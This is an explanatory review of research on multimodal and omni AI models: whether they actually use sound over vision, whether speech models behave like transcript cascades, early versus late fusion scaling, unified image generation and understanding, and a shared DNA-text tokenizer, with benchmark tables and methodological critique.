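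Most of the experiments used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. Its sound descriptions scored 60% on clips with their own soundtrack and 23% on clips with a mismatched one.

To find out whether the model had processed the sounds at all, the team used the logit lens, which passes each sound token's internal vector through the model's own output layer to get the most likely word. In the last five layers, this produced words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. These words covered 61.4% of the audible content, as scored by the language model. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an even wider gap on mismatched clips, with 75.4% in its internal vectors and 22.1% in its descriptions. VideoLLaMA 2.1 had 59.9% and 34.1%.

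These pairs of numbers exaggerate the loss somewhat. A description's score drops when the model invents sounds, but the score for the decoded words counts only how many of the real sounds they cover, so wrong words don't lower it.

The mismatched clips are also artificial. In most videos the sounds come from something in view, so it is reasonable for a model trained on such videos to guess the sound from the picture. Off-screen sirens and voices do occur, but too rarely for the team to collect many examples. Still, the prompt asked explicitly for the sounds, and a dog on screen is poor evidence of barking when the soundtrack contains only a siren.

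### Where does the sound get lost?

In the first few layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, 40% to 50% of the attention from the description's words went to the sound tokens. That share then dropped to nearly zero, while the share going to the video rose to between 20% and 40% in the later layers. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) reports a similar early bias toward sound on other tasks. Sound received more attention than images or video in each of the first eight layers, and at layer 2 video received only a quarter as much as sound, even though there were more video tokens.

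Attention weights can mislead, so Selvakumar and colleagues also used attention knockout, blocking either the sound or the video in nine neighbouring layers at a time. On ordinary clips, blocking the sound made descriptions of the sound only about 10% worse, so the model could work out most of what it reported from the picture. On mismatched clips, blocking the sound lowered the score by up to half. Blocking the video in the last layers raised the score by about half, which is the study's best evidence that the picture interferes with the model's use of the sound. Blocking the video also improved VideoLLaMA 2.1 sharply and MiniCPM-o 2.6 to a lesser extent.

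Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account in *From Senses to Decisions*. They gave the same Qwen model multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos. Attention to the video jumped at layer 31, but it went to attention sinks, a few tokens that attract attention without contributing any content. When the team blocked all text from attending to the video and sound from that layer onwards, accuracy barely changed, from 42.2% to 42.5%. By then the model had already moved the relevant information into the question's tokens, and it used those to answer. The team suggests that the late mixing in the earlier study may also have reflected sinks.

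Sinks could explain why attention to the video rises in the late layers. They explain the knockout result less well, since blocking tokens that carry no content shouldn't help a model describe a siren. The two tasks may work differently. A model that writes a description may need to draw on the video again for each new word, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. The nine-layer blocks also covered layers before layer 31, so they may have interrupted some of the transfer that Suharitdamrong and colleagues place in earlier layers.

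The same team found that the model's use of sound broadly followed what the question required. It drew on both picture and sound for questions that need both, such as what a man in a blue shirt says right before he changes into a red jacket. However, the analysis includes only the questions the model answered correctly, which were about 42% of the total, when guessing would give 25%. Some of those correct answers also look doubtful as evidence that the model was listening. When the question was who spoke most quietly, the answer depended mainly on the video. The team suggests that the model has to find a speaker, such as the man with glasses, before it can judge his voice, but a guess based on looks would produce the same pattern.

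The preference for vision may arise because many omni models start from a vision-language model or learn largely from its training data. Selvakumar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language relative of Qwen2.5-Omni, the same videos without sound, along with the omni model's description up to a given word, and checked what it predicted next. Of the omni model's tokens that described sounds, 66% were the vision model's top prediction and 85% were among its top three. One clip showed a helicopter over a city while a baby cried and a child talked. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter sound as "clear and distinct", as the vision model would have. It also mentioned a child speaking, but those words did not match the vision model's predictions.

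InternOmni, whose developers added sound to a finished vision-language model, showed the same resemblance, with 71% of such tokens matching the first choice. The method inflates these figures because a half-written sentence makes many next tokens easy to predict without any video or sound. The resemblance is consistent with the models inheriting their bias, but only a comparison of models trained with different amounts of sound could confirm this.

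### When is it a mistake to ignore the sound?

If someone asks what a video shows, the model should ignore an unrelated soundtrack. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, therefore asked two questions about every clip, one about the picture and one about the sound. Their benchmark, MMA-Bench, has 658 clips in which a visible object makes the only sound, and a copy of each with a different soundtrack. These are the percentages of correct answers:

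| Model | Sound, original | Sound, swapped | Picture, original | Picture, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 25.0 | 97.9 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 59.2 | 4.0 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 57.4 | 14.6 | 92.9 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 46.6 | 25.2 | 76.7 | 58.7 |

The Gemini models correctly ignored the swapped sound when asked about the picture, and their accuracy hardly fell. But when asked about the sound, they wrongly relied on the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni had trouble with both kinds of question, so its problem was more a failure to stick to the relevant input than a fixed preference for vision.

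Visual dominance can't explain the modest scores on the original clips. A model that only named the object in view should have done about as well on the sound question as on the picture question, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37 points lower on sound. The wording of the question or the answer labels may have caused some of the errors. When Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the sound question rose from 46.6% to 54.4%, although the best response would have been to say there was no sound.

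Text or sound sometimes overrides vision. A false caption before the question cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 76.7% to 37.8% on pictures and from 46.6% to 12.0% on sounds, a bigger drop than swapping the soundtrack caused. *C³PO* (2026) reports that models often relied on text or sound when the video contradicted it. People and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored very differently on its test, though Gemini had generated the items and another AI model graded the answers.

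*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight open models with questions that contain a false claim about what happens in a film clip. Some models answered as if the claim were true, while others rejected so many questions that they also turned down reasonable ones. The models accepted false claims about sound far more often than false claims about the picture. The open models' internal vectors reflected the conflict reliably when it concerned the picture and more weakly when it concerned the sound. So part of the trouble with sound in these longer clips lies in perception, and better use of what the model has already processed would not be enough.

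### How much of the answer comes from the picture?

A single swapped soundtrack shows that the picture can mislead a model, but not how much the picture and the sound each contribute to the answer. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measured both by taking two clips and trying all four combinations of picture and sound. Suppose one clip shows and plays a cello, the other shows and plays a trumpet, and the question is whether there is a cello sound. For each combination, let $m$ be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", with the first subscript for the picture and the second for the sound ($c$ for cello, $t$ for trumpet). The effects of the sound and the picture are then

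$$E_A=\tfrac12\big[(m_{cc}-m_{ct})+(m_{tc}-m_{tt})\big],\qquad E_V=\tfrac12\big[(m_{cc}-m_{tc})+(m_{ct}-m_{tt})\big]$$

and the picture's share of the total is the Shortcut Index:

$$\text{SI}=\frac{|E_V|}{|E_A|+|E_V|}$$

For a question about sound, the index should be 0. Suppose a model gives $m=2$ when the picture and the sound are both of the cello, $-2$ when both are of the trumpet, and 0 when they conflict. Both effects are then 2, and the index is 0.5. This model answers every ordinary clip correctly but favors neither instrument when the picture and the sound conflict.

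Ma and Lin found an index close to one half in versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and in MiniCPM-o 2.6. Further training had not removed the problem. In an ordinary clip, the picture and the sound support the same answer, so a model that answers from the picture gets the same reward as one that uses the sound. Some developers have another model judge whether the reasoning uses the right input, but rewards based on these judgments increased the effect of the picture.

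### Training on swapped soundtracks

If the cause is that picture and sound nearly always agree in training, then training on examples where they disagree should help. Ma and Lin trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni on all four combinations of picture and sound, and took each correct answer from the modality the question asked about. Across these, the picture predicts the answer to a sound question no better than chance. It does determine the answer to a picture question, so the model has to learn to choose its input based on the question.

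On questions Ma and Lin had kept out of training, the Shortcut Index fell by 59.9%, which would take it from about one half to about one fifth. When picture and sound conflicted, the model's answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. The improvement carried over to another dataset and remained after later reinforcement learning. The picture still had some influence on answers it should not have affected.

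Chen and colleagues used a similar method with a larger effect. They combined 1,207 ordinary clips with ten swapped soundtracks each and trained Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on both kinds of question. Its accuracy on swapped sounds rose from 25.2% to 79.8%, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training also lowered its score on sound questions about muted clips from 54.4% to 16.2%, which is an improvement because the model had stopped guessing the missing sound from the picture.

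Part of the gain probably came from practice with the test's format. The training used the same kind of question and the same source of clips as the test, and accuracy also rose on sounds that matched the picture, from 46.6% to 88.1%. The gains were smaller on AVHBench, an independent test of whether models report sights and sounds that aren't there. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.9% when the picture suggested a false sound, and from 80.7% to 85.3% when the sound suggested a false sight.

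AVHBench also tests whether models can tell if a soundtrack belongs with a video. The model scored 49.6% on this yes-or-no task both before and after training. As with the lamp and the tone, the answer depends on both inputs together. Training on swapped soundtracks had taught the model to pick the right input but did not help it compare two inputs.

Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* that VideoLLaMA 2 was similarly close to chance at judging whether sound and video match. They tried three ways of aligning the two in time. Closer alignment changed how often the model answered "yes" but did not make it better at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones.

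### Which sound goes with which event?

Many real questions depend on timing. A clip may show several actions, and a model can tell which one happened during a bang only if it lines up the sound with the video. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (2026) describes a test that delays the soundtrack so that the sound coincides with a different action. In one example, an eight-second delay changed the correct option from D to A, but the model chose D both times. The paper proposes a remedy that needs no training, in which the system compares the model's predictions with the soundtrack aligned and misaligned, then favours the answers that depend on the timing.

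Scenes with several speakers raise the same problem. In *Uncovering Ordinal-Matching Bias in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2026) made synthetic videos in which several people each say one word. Three open models tended to match voices to faces by order, assigning the first word to the face at the top left and each later word to the next face. Lip movements, which show who is speaking, had little influence. The models had evidently processed both the words and the faces, so this is a clearer failure of integration than a misheard sound would be.

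Training on only 400 synthetic videos reduced the bias and improved scores on three benchmarks of real videos, by an average of 8.27% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 2.57% for video-SALMONN2+. Since so little training reduced the bias, it is more likely to be a learned tendency than a limit of the architecture.

### Do audio-visual benchmarks require both inputs?

A high score on an audio-visual benchmark is little evidence that a model uses sound if the model could do as well without it. In *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026), a team at the Chinese company StepFun gave the questions from nine benchmarks to Qwen3-VL, which doesn't accept audio, and removed every question it answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni, both in their 30-billion-parameter reasoning versions.

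| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL, no sound | Qwen3-Omni, with sound | Questions left | Qwen3-Omni on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 54.6 | 70.7 | 20% | 42.6 |
| WorldSense | 40.6 | 51.3 | 28% | 27.7 |
| OmniBench | 35.7 | 54.9 | 37% | 32.2 |
| Video-Holmes | 44.7 | 53.6 | 48% | 46.3 |
| UNO-Bench | 32.3 | 52.2 | 23% | 37.6 |

The share of questions removed overstates how many can be answered from the picture alone. On a question with four options, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts about 99% of the time ($1-0.75^{16}$). The filter therefore left mainly questions on which Qwen3-VL kept making the same mistake. These may be unusually hard as well as dependent on sound, so the last column isn't a fair measure of how well Qwen3-Omni combines its inputs.

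The first two columns are more informative. The model with sound scored 9 to 20 points higher, so the soundtrack probably helped, but the model without sound still reached more than three-quarters of that score on Daily-Omni and WorldSense. OmniBench and UNO-Bench depend more on sound. Between the versions without reasoning training, the gap on Daily-Omni was only 4 points. The two models also differ in their training, so a better test would run Qwen3-Omni with the sound muted. These figures are for an earlier generation of models than Qwen3.5-Omni.

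A second input can make a model perform worse on tasks that need only one. *AVI-Bench* (2026) reports that most models improved on several tasks when the testers removed the unneeded sound or picture, much as Gemini 2.0 Flash did better without the sound in XModBench. A well-integrated model would perform equally well with or without the unneeded input.

### When does a speech model behave like a transcript reader?

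Even when there is no picture, a model can rely on the words in speech and neglect the rest of the sound. One reason developers promote models that take in speech directly is that a cascade loses tone and emphasis. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asked whether these models do anything that a cascade doesn't.

The hypothesis uses mutual information. Let $A$ be the recording, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the right answer. The extra information in the sound is

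$$\Delta I_Y=I(A;Y)-I(T;Y)$$

$\Delta I_Y$ is close to zero for a question about the topic of a news report, because the words are enough to answer it, but it can be large for sarcasm. Billa hypothesizes that when $\Delta I_Y$ is close to zero, a speech model and a cascade that uses the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. This prediction doesn't follow from the mathematics and could turn out false, since two systems with the same information can still reason differently.

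Billa compared four speech models with five cascades. Three of the cascades joined OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to the same language model that one of the speech models uses. Without this matching, a gap caused by the language models' reasoning could be mistaken for one caused by how well the systems listen. The other two cascades used another language model with a stronger or weaker recogniser. Four of the six tasks need only a transcript: trivia, news topics, the sentiment of film reviews and common-sense questions. The other two tasks, recognising seven emotions in *Friends* and detecting sarcasm in various shows, use television clips and depend partly on the voice.

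These are the percentages of correct answers on the five tasks with fixed options:

| Task | Cascade with large Whisper | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Sentiment | 88.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Common sense | 79.3 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 80.2 |
| Emotion | 51.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
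| Sarcasm | 60.0 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 68.1 |

The cascade has no access to tone, yet it recognised emotions as well as Gemini and better than the three open speech models. Gemini did clearly better only on sarcasm, which may be due to the sound or to better reasoning about the words. The cascade uses a different language model from the speech models, so the table alone can't show how each model processes sound.

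For that, Billa measured agreement with the matched cascades, question by question. Cohen's kappa corrects the rate of agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

On news topics, Ultravox and its matched cascade had a $\kappa$, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.93. Two systems would get this value if they agreed on 95% of questions and were expected to agree on 25% by chance. When Ultravox and the cascade were both wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in most of these cases they had the words right. On common-sense questions, Ultravox's $\kappa$ was 0.65 with the mismatched cascade and 0.78 with the matched one, so part of the apparent difference between Ultravox and the mismatched cascade came from the language model.

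Qwen2-Audio fits the hypothesis less well. Its $\kappa$ with the matched cascade was only 0.54 on sentiment, a task that can be solved from a transcript, and 0.05 on sarcasm. Its accuracy on sarcasm was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so the low agreement doesn't show that it made good use of tone. Phi-4-Multimodal agreed closely with its cascade on news topics (0.85) but not on emotions (0.23), where it had the lowest accuracy of all.

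Ignoring the voice was reasonable on the tasks that a transcript can solve, because synthetic voices read those questions aloud and there was little expression to use. The cascade has an advantage on such tasks when the recording is poor. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy on sentiment fell by 10.2 points and the cascade's by 2.6, so Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead on clean recordings to 5.6 points behind.

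### What happens without the text inside?

Billa used the logit lens to look for a hidden transcript inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Words from the recording appeared at the sound tokens, especially in the late layers. At the last layer of Ultravox, 34% of the decoded tokens occurred in the true transcript. Billa then gave this rough text to a separate copy of the same language model. The copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's almost perfectly on news topics ($\kappa=0.94$) but poorly on sentiment (0.14). Rough text can keep enough keywords to identify a story's topic while losing a "not" that reverses a review's meaning. Ultravox still judged sentiment well, so it must have used information that the decoded text did not contain.

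Billa then tested whether the models need this internal text by erasing it with LEACE, a method that removes the directions in a model's vectors from which a linear predictor could recover a chosen property. Removing word-predicting directions from nine layers at once reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.3% on every task in both models. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%.

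Billa concludes that the models need text representations for their predictions. But the near-zero scores suggest more general damage, because a model that had lost the words but could still answer would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The erasure continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have destroyed the model's ability to write one. A milder erasure, aimed at sequences of letters, lowered Ultravox's sentiment score from 86.1% to 63.8%.

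In the gentler test of the voice, removing the directions for pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 3.1 points on emotions and 4.0 on sarcasm, though a probe could still detect both properties in the last layers. Qwen2-Audio lost 18 points on emotions, but it lost even more when Billa removed random directions, so the drop may reflect general fragility.

### Can a model learn to use tone of voice?

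Other studies also find that a model's internal vectors encode tone of voice but that tone has little effect on the output. This weakness is common, but not all models have it. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) divides audio models into those that judge tone mostly from the words and those that judge it from the sound of the voice.

Whether a model uses what it hears also depends on how the task is set up. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro as judges of voice assistants. In each pair of conversations, the words were identical until the assistant's last reply, but the speaker's emotion changed at a different point, which affected what a good reply would be. The judges were 52% to 60% accurate when they heard one conversation at a time and 74% to 81% accurate when they could compare two. The models could evidently pick up the emotion well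 enough to use it when comparing conversations, but they often failed to apply it to a single conversation, which is what a voice assistant has to do.

Billa suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words but different delivery, such as a sincere and a sarcastic reading of one sentence. A model that uses only the transcript can't tell the two recordings apart. Training on swapped soundtracks relies on the same idea, but Billa did not test the suggestion.

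Ordinary training on audio questions may raise a model's scores without teaching it to use what it hears. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) examined four methods of further training on two base models, along with six other open models. Much of the improvement on two audio benchmarks remained when the researchers replaced the training recordings with silence. The improvement largely vanished when they removed the answer options from the test, so the models had mostly learned to pick likely answers from the text.

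## Does training on every modality at once tie them together?

Further training can leave a model's reliance on text largely unchanged, so some researchers look for the cause in how developers build these systems. A common proposal is to train one network on every modality from the start, instead of connecting parts that learned separately. This combines the idea that the parts should learn together with the idea that the modalities should share a network from the first layer, and the two ideas need separate tests.

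### Early and late fusion from scratch

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on text and images. In their main comparison, the early-fusion and late-fusion models both started from random weights, with no pretrained language model or image encoder, so any difference between them would come from the design. The usual training mix was 45% captioned images, 45% web documents containing both text and images, and 10% plain text.

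A fair comparison has to give both designs the same amount of computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The totals for early and late fusion are

$$C_{\text{early}}=6ND,\qquad C_{\text{late}}=6(ND+N_vD_v)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the backbone and $D$ the number of tokens it processes. The late-fusion model also has an image encoder, with $N_v$ parameters and $D_v$ image tokens. For example, a backbone with 1 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens needs $1.8\times10^{21}$ operations. Suppose half the tokens come from images and an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters processes them first. That adds 15%, so a late-fusion model with the same budget has to use a smaller backbone or fewer tokens.

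The team measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on text it had not seen in training. They fitted the results to a curve:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The lowest loss for a given compute budget $C$ was proportional to about $C^{-0.049}$ in both designs, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. Early fusion had slightly lower loss at small budgets, and the difference shrank in larger models. Early-fusion models also trained faster and used less memory. Late-fusion models needed more parameters to reach their best loss, though the paper gives different exponents in its text and table for how many more.

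This result counts against the idea that late fusion is itself a handicap. To test whether separate training is a handicap, Shukor and colleagues compared early-fusion models trained from scratch with others that started from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The pretrained models started ahead. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and mixed documents. The comparison did not include a pretrained image encoder, so it tested only one of the two pretrained parts that are usually combined.

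### What sparse experts changed

The team also tried a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. A model with eight experts has far more total parameters than an ordinary model but uses about as many per token. These sparse models reached a lower loss than ordinary ones with the same number of active parameters, and the advantage was largest in small models. They also benefited more from extra data. With ten times the computation, the best sparse model would use about 4.5 times as many tokens and 2.3 times as many active parameters, compared with about 3.0 and 3.4 times for ordinary early-fusion models.

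Nobody told the router which tokens came from images, but the experts still specialised. Shukor and colleagues scored each expert by

$$1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of its tokens that come from images. An expert that handles both kinds equally scores 0, one that handles a single kind scores 1, and one with 90% image tokens scores about 0.53. Specialisation was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and higher again at the end. A fixed rule that sent all image tokens to one expert and all text tokens to another worked less well than the learned router, although the learned router also had more experts to choose from.

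Joint training therefore did not make the model process text and images the same way throughout. Later work on encoder-free models, such as Harwath and colleagues' tests of Gemma 4 12B, is consistent with this.

### What equal loss can hide

Two models with the same loss may still differ in how well they combine their inputs, because few of the predicted tokens require both. In the lamp-and-tone example, a model that can't combine them loses one bit on each answer. If one token in a hundred is such an answer, the failure raises the average loss by 0.01 bits, or about 0.007 nats, the unit these studies normally use. Shukor and colleagues' fitted curves miss the measured losses by 0.86% on average, which is about 0.02 for a loss of 2.5 and so larger than the increase from a complete failure to combine the inputs.

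Shukor and colleagues also fine-tuned three models with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about pictures. Average accuracy was 46.8% for late fusion, 47.6% for early fusion and 48.2% for early fusion with sparse experts. Most of the gain came from questions about writing in photographs, where the scores were 25.8%, 28.1% and 30.0%, in the same order. These tests don't distinguish how well a model reads an image from how well it combines the image with text. The models were also small, and the pictures were only 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers leave open how well their results predict performance on other tasks or at much larger scales.

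### Does learning to draw help a model see?

Another hope for joint training is that learning to make pictures will help a model understand them. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UniG2U-Bench* with about 3,000 questions across 30 kinds of task, including mazes, geometry, charts and optical illusions. They compared each unified model with a base model that only interprets images. They chose tasks where a drawing could plausibly help, so the test should have favoured the unified models.

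Of the 21 unified models in the results, 17 scored below their base model. The exceptions were Bagel, Janus-Pro, AIA and MMaDA. Some models were tested both answering directly and drawing a picture to work from first. The table shows overall accuracy in percent for some of them.

| Unified model | Base | Direct answer | Drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 33.4 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 25.9 | 27.4 | not tested |
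| AIA | 25.9 | 28.7 | not tested |
| MMaDA | 17.1 | 21.1 | not tested |
| OmniGen2 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| Show-o2 | 33.4 | 31.6 | 26.6 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| MammothModa2 | 37.8 | 30.0 | not tested |

Several of these differences are hard to interpret. When a unified model had no matching vision-language model, Wen and colleagues used the closest one available. They compared Bagel, which was developed from the language model Qwen2.5, with LLaVA-OneVision. AIA was developed from Janus-Pro and gains only 1.3 points over it. Janus-Pro itself improved overall but fell from 74% to 29% on charts. MammothModa2's large loss includes a drop from 39% to exactly 0% in geometry, which may reflect badly formatted answers as much as lost ability. JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL have identical scores in all seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

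With 3,000 questions and accuracy near a third, chance alone could produce differences of about two points. A single difference that small therefore means little, but chance is a less likely explanation for 17 losses out of 21. The results don't support the idea that learning to generate images generally improves understanding.

Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between the two training goals. They reject forgetting as an explanation because the models also trained on plenty of image-understanding data, but they did not test this directly. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same understanding data and add image generation to only one.

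They also report that unified models with the same base gain and lose on similar tasks, and infer that inherited representations matter more than how a model generates images. Part of this similarity comes from subtracting the same base scores from both models' scores. Even if the two models' scores and the base's were all uncorrelated and varied equally across tasks, the differences would correlate at 0.5.

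### When drawing helps

Drawing an intermediate picture helped mainly when a task required tracking several steps. Bagel's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 28.1% on mazes and from 0.9% to 19.5% on sliding puzzles. In a maze, the model can draw its position after each move and continue from the new picture, so it doesn't have to remember the whole route.

The benefit of drawing depends on the quality of the picture. Ovis-U1 fell from 13.4% to 0.3% on mazes and from 33.4% to 0.7% on sliding puzzles. Wen and colleagues found that such models often produced pictures that broke the rules of the task and then reasoned from them. On simple recognition tasks, the pictures were more faithful but added little because the models already had the original image.

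Some spatial gains also appeared without a drawing. On multi-step spatial questions, Bagel scored 26% and Show-o2 27%, compared with 17% for LLaVA-OneVision. Learning to generate images could have improved how Bagel and Show-o2 represent space, but other explanations are possible because the compared systems were built on different base models and the task has only about 100 questions.

### Can a model draw what it can name?

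*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* tests whether a model can use the same knowledge to answer in words and to generate an image. Its benchmark, GapEval, has 646 questions that can be answered either way, with prompts such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him." Another AI model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's on 92% of a sample of 200.

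If success in words were unrelated to success in pictures, the share of questions answered correctly in both forms would be the product of the two accuracies. In any case, that share can't exceed the lower accuracy. The table shows both calculated values beside GapEval's percentages.

| Model and task | Words | Picture | Both | Both, if unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, world knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 58.5 |
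| GPT-Image-1, world knowledge | 95.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-Image-1, reasoning | 73.0 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 40.9 | 56.1 |

Bagel's successes in words and pictures overlap hardly more than they would by chance. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 shows a clearer connection between the two in reasoning. Small differences in these data deserve caution, because the published reasoning results have another model, UniPic2, getting both the words and the picture right more often than it got the picture right, which is impossible.

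GapEval also has a gap score from 0 to 100, based on a statistical model that separates a system's ability from the difficulty of the task. Ability $\theta$ and difficulty $\beta$ give the probability of success:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The score was 50.6 for GPT-Image-1, 71.5 for Bagel and 89.5 for OmniGen2. A high score doesn't by itself show that a model keeps its knowledge in separate places. FLUX.1-dev, which only generates images, got 57.1% of the world-knowledge pictures right, about as many as Bagel, so the difficulty may be drawing a recognisable likeness.

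UniWorld-V1 had the smallest gap in world knowledge, 12.6, and answered 93.3% of questions correctly in words and 92.7% in pictures. According to Wen and colleagues, it keeps its vision-language model frozen and attaches a separate image generator. A system can therefore use the same knowledge in words and in pictures even if its parts weren't all trained together.

The researchers then taught Show-o, OmniGen2 and Bagel false facts through either understanding or generation, and tested both. For example, they trained a model to treat a microwave oven as a rice cooker. Training on understanding sharply changed what the models called things but hardly changed what they drew, and training on generation had the opposite effect. A little more carried over between the two when the researchers added new facts instead of changing old ones.

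This is close to the transfer test needed to support a claim of full integration, and the models largely failed it. But the experiment used only about 100 facts and held back a fifth of them for testing. Some of the failure may also be unrelated to modality. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A" even when both are text. Naming a picture and drawing from a name are also reversals of each other, so a text-only comparison would show how much of the failure comes from changing modality.

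### Useful detail on the generating side

Unified models may still hold visual detail that they don't use when answering questions. Many of them understand images using internal vectors from a CLIP-like encoder, but generate images using a second set that keeps enough detail to rebuild the picture. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets in six models, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one object, attribute, number or spatial relation.

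A representation could react to an edit only because many pixels changed. The team therefore made a control picture for each pair, with a pixel change of the same overall size in the same region. If $\rho$ is the strongest local change in the vectors, their measure of sensitivity is in effect

$$C=\log\frac{\rho(\text{original},\text{edited})}{\rho(\text{original},\text{control})}$$

A value of 0 means the vectors changed no more for the meaningful edit than for the control. The generation-side vectors were more sensitive than the understanding-side vectors in all 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of edit. They also responded strongly to edits the understanding side missed more often than the reverse. Scrambling the image's blocks reduced the generation side's advantage, so that advantage depends partly on where things are in the image.

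Ru and colleagues then built GAFU to use this detail. A small network compresses the generation-side vectors into a fixed set of tokens. After each backbone layer, the text tokens can attend to this set and draw on information that helps answer the question. During training, the team sometimes supplied tokens from a different picture and rewarded the model for doing better with the right ones, so that it would learn to rely on them.

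Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, GAFU raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from 53.6% to 59.6% for Bagel, from 44.9% to 48.5% for Janus-Pro and from 41.4% to 45.3% for the smaller model Lance. The way the backbone received the detail also mattered. On VStar-Bench, which asks about small details, Bagel scored 47.1% with GAFU but 40.8% when the new tokens were simply added to its usual image tokens.

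These results fit with Wen and colleagues' finding that the detail is present but ordinary joint training does not reliably lead the model to use it in its answers. They are weaker evidence that learning to draw improves understanding, because the compression network also trained on a million extra images, and any encoder that preserves fine detail might have helped. A control could separate the two explanations by giving the model vectors from a detailed encoder that plays no role in generation.

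### One tokenizer for DNA and text

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the boundary between modalities at the input. In *Mind the Gap No More*, they gave a language model one vocabulary for DNA and English. Their system, One Tokenizer, cuts DNA into pieces of six symbols. Each position has five possible symbols, so there are $5^6=15{,}625$ possible pieces, which the team added to the more than 150,000 text tokens of Qwen3-1.7B. The model looks up the vectors for DNA and words in one table and processes them in the same network, with no encoder or adapter.

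Li and colleagues argue that this design has no modality gap. They divide the distance between the two modalities' average vectors, $c_A$ and $c_B$, by the typical spread within each modality:

$$\Delta=\frac{\|c_A-c_B\|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/2}}$$

If the starting vectors for both modalities are random draws from the same distribution, the gap between their averages tends to zero as the vocabulary grows. In practice, only the DNA vectors were new, since Qwen's text vectors had already been trained.

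The team extends the argument to deeper layers by assuming that each layer is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how far it can push two points apart. But such a layer can still move points closer together, so the assumption alone can't show that an assembled model must keep its gap. A shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee closeness after training either. Chameleon has one, yet the narrow-gate study found its image and text vectors almost at right angles.

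One Tokenizer outperformed BioReason and SeqCLIP, two systems with separate DNA encoders. In a test with 37 disease classes, its accuracy was 99.3%, compared with 88.4% for BioReason and 87.5% for SeqCLIP. On 18 tasks about DNA sequences, it scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The encoder-based systems scored between 0.54 and 0.56.

However, Li and colleagues updated all of One Tokenizer's weights but tuned SeqCLIP with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. When they froze One Tokenizer's DNA vectors and trained the rest, its accuracy on the disease test fell to 86.8%, slightly below SeqCLIP's. Its score on the sequence tasks also fell, to 0.54 when they cut the DNA into single letters and to 0.53 when they cut it into pieces of seven. The shared vocabulary was therefore not enough to produce One Tokenizer's results without trained DNA vectors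 and pieces of a suitable length.

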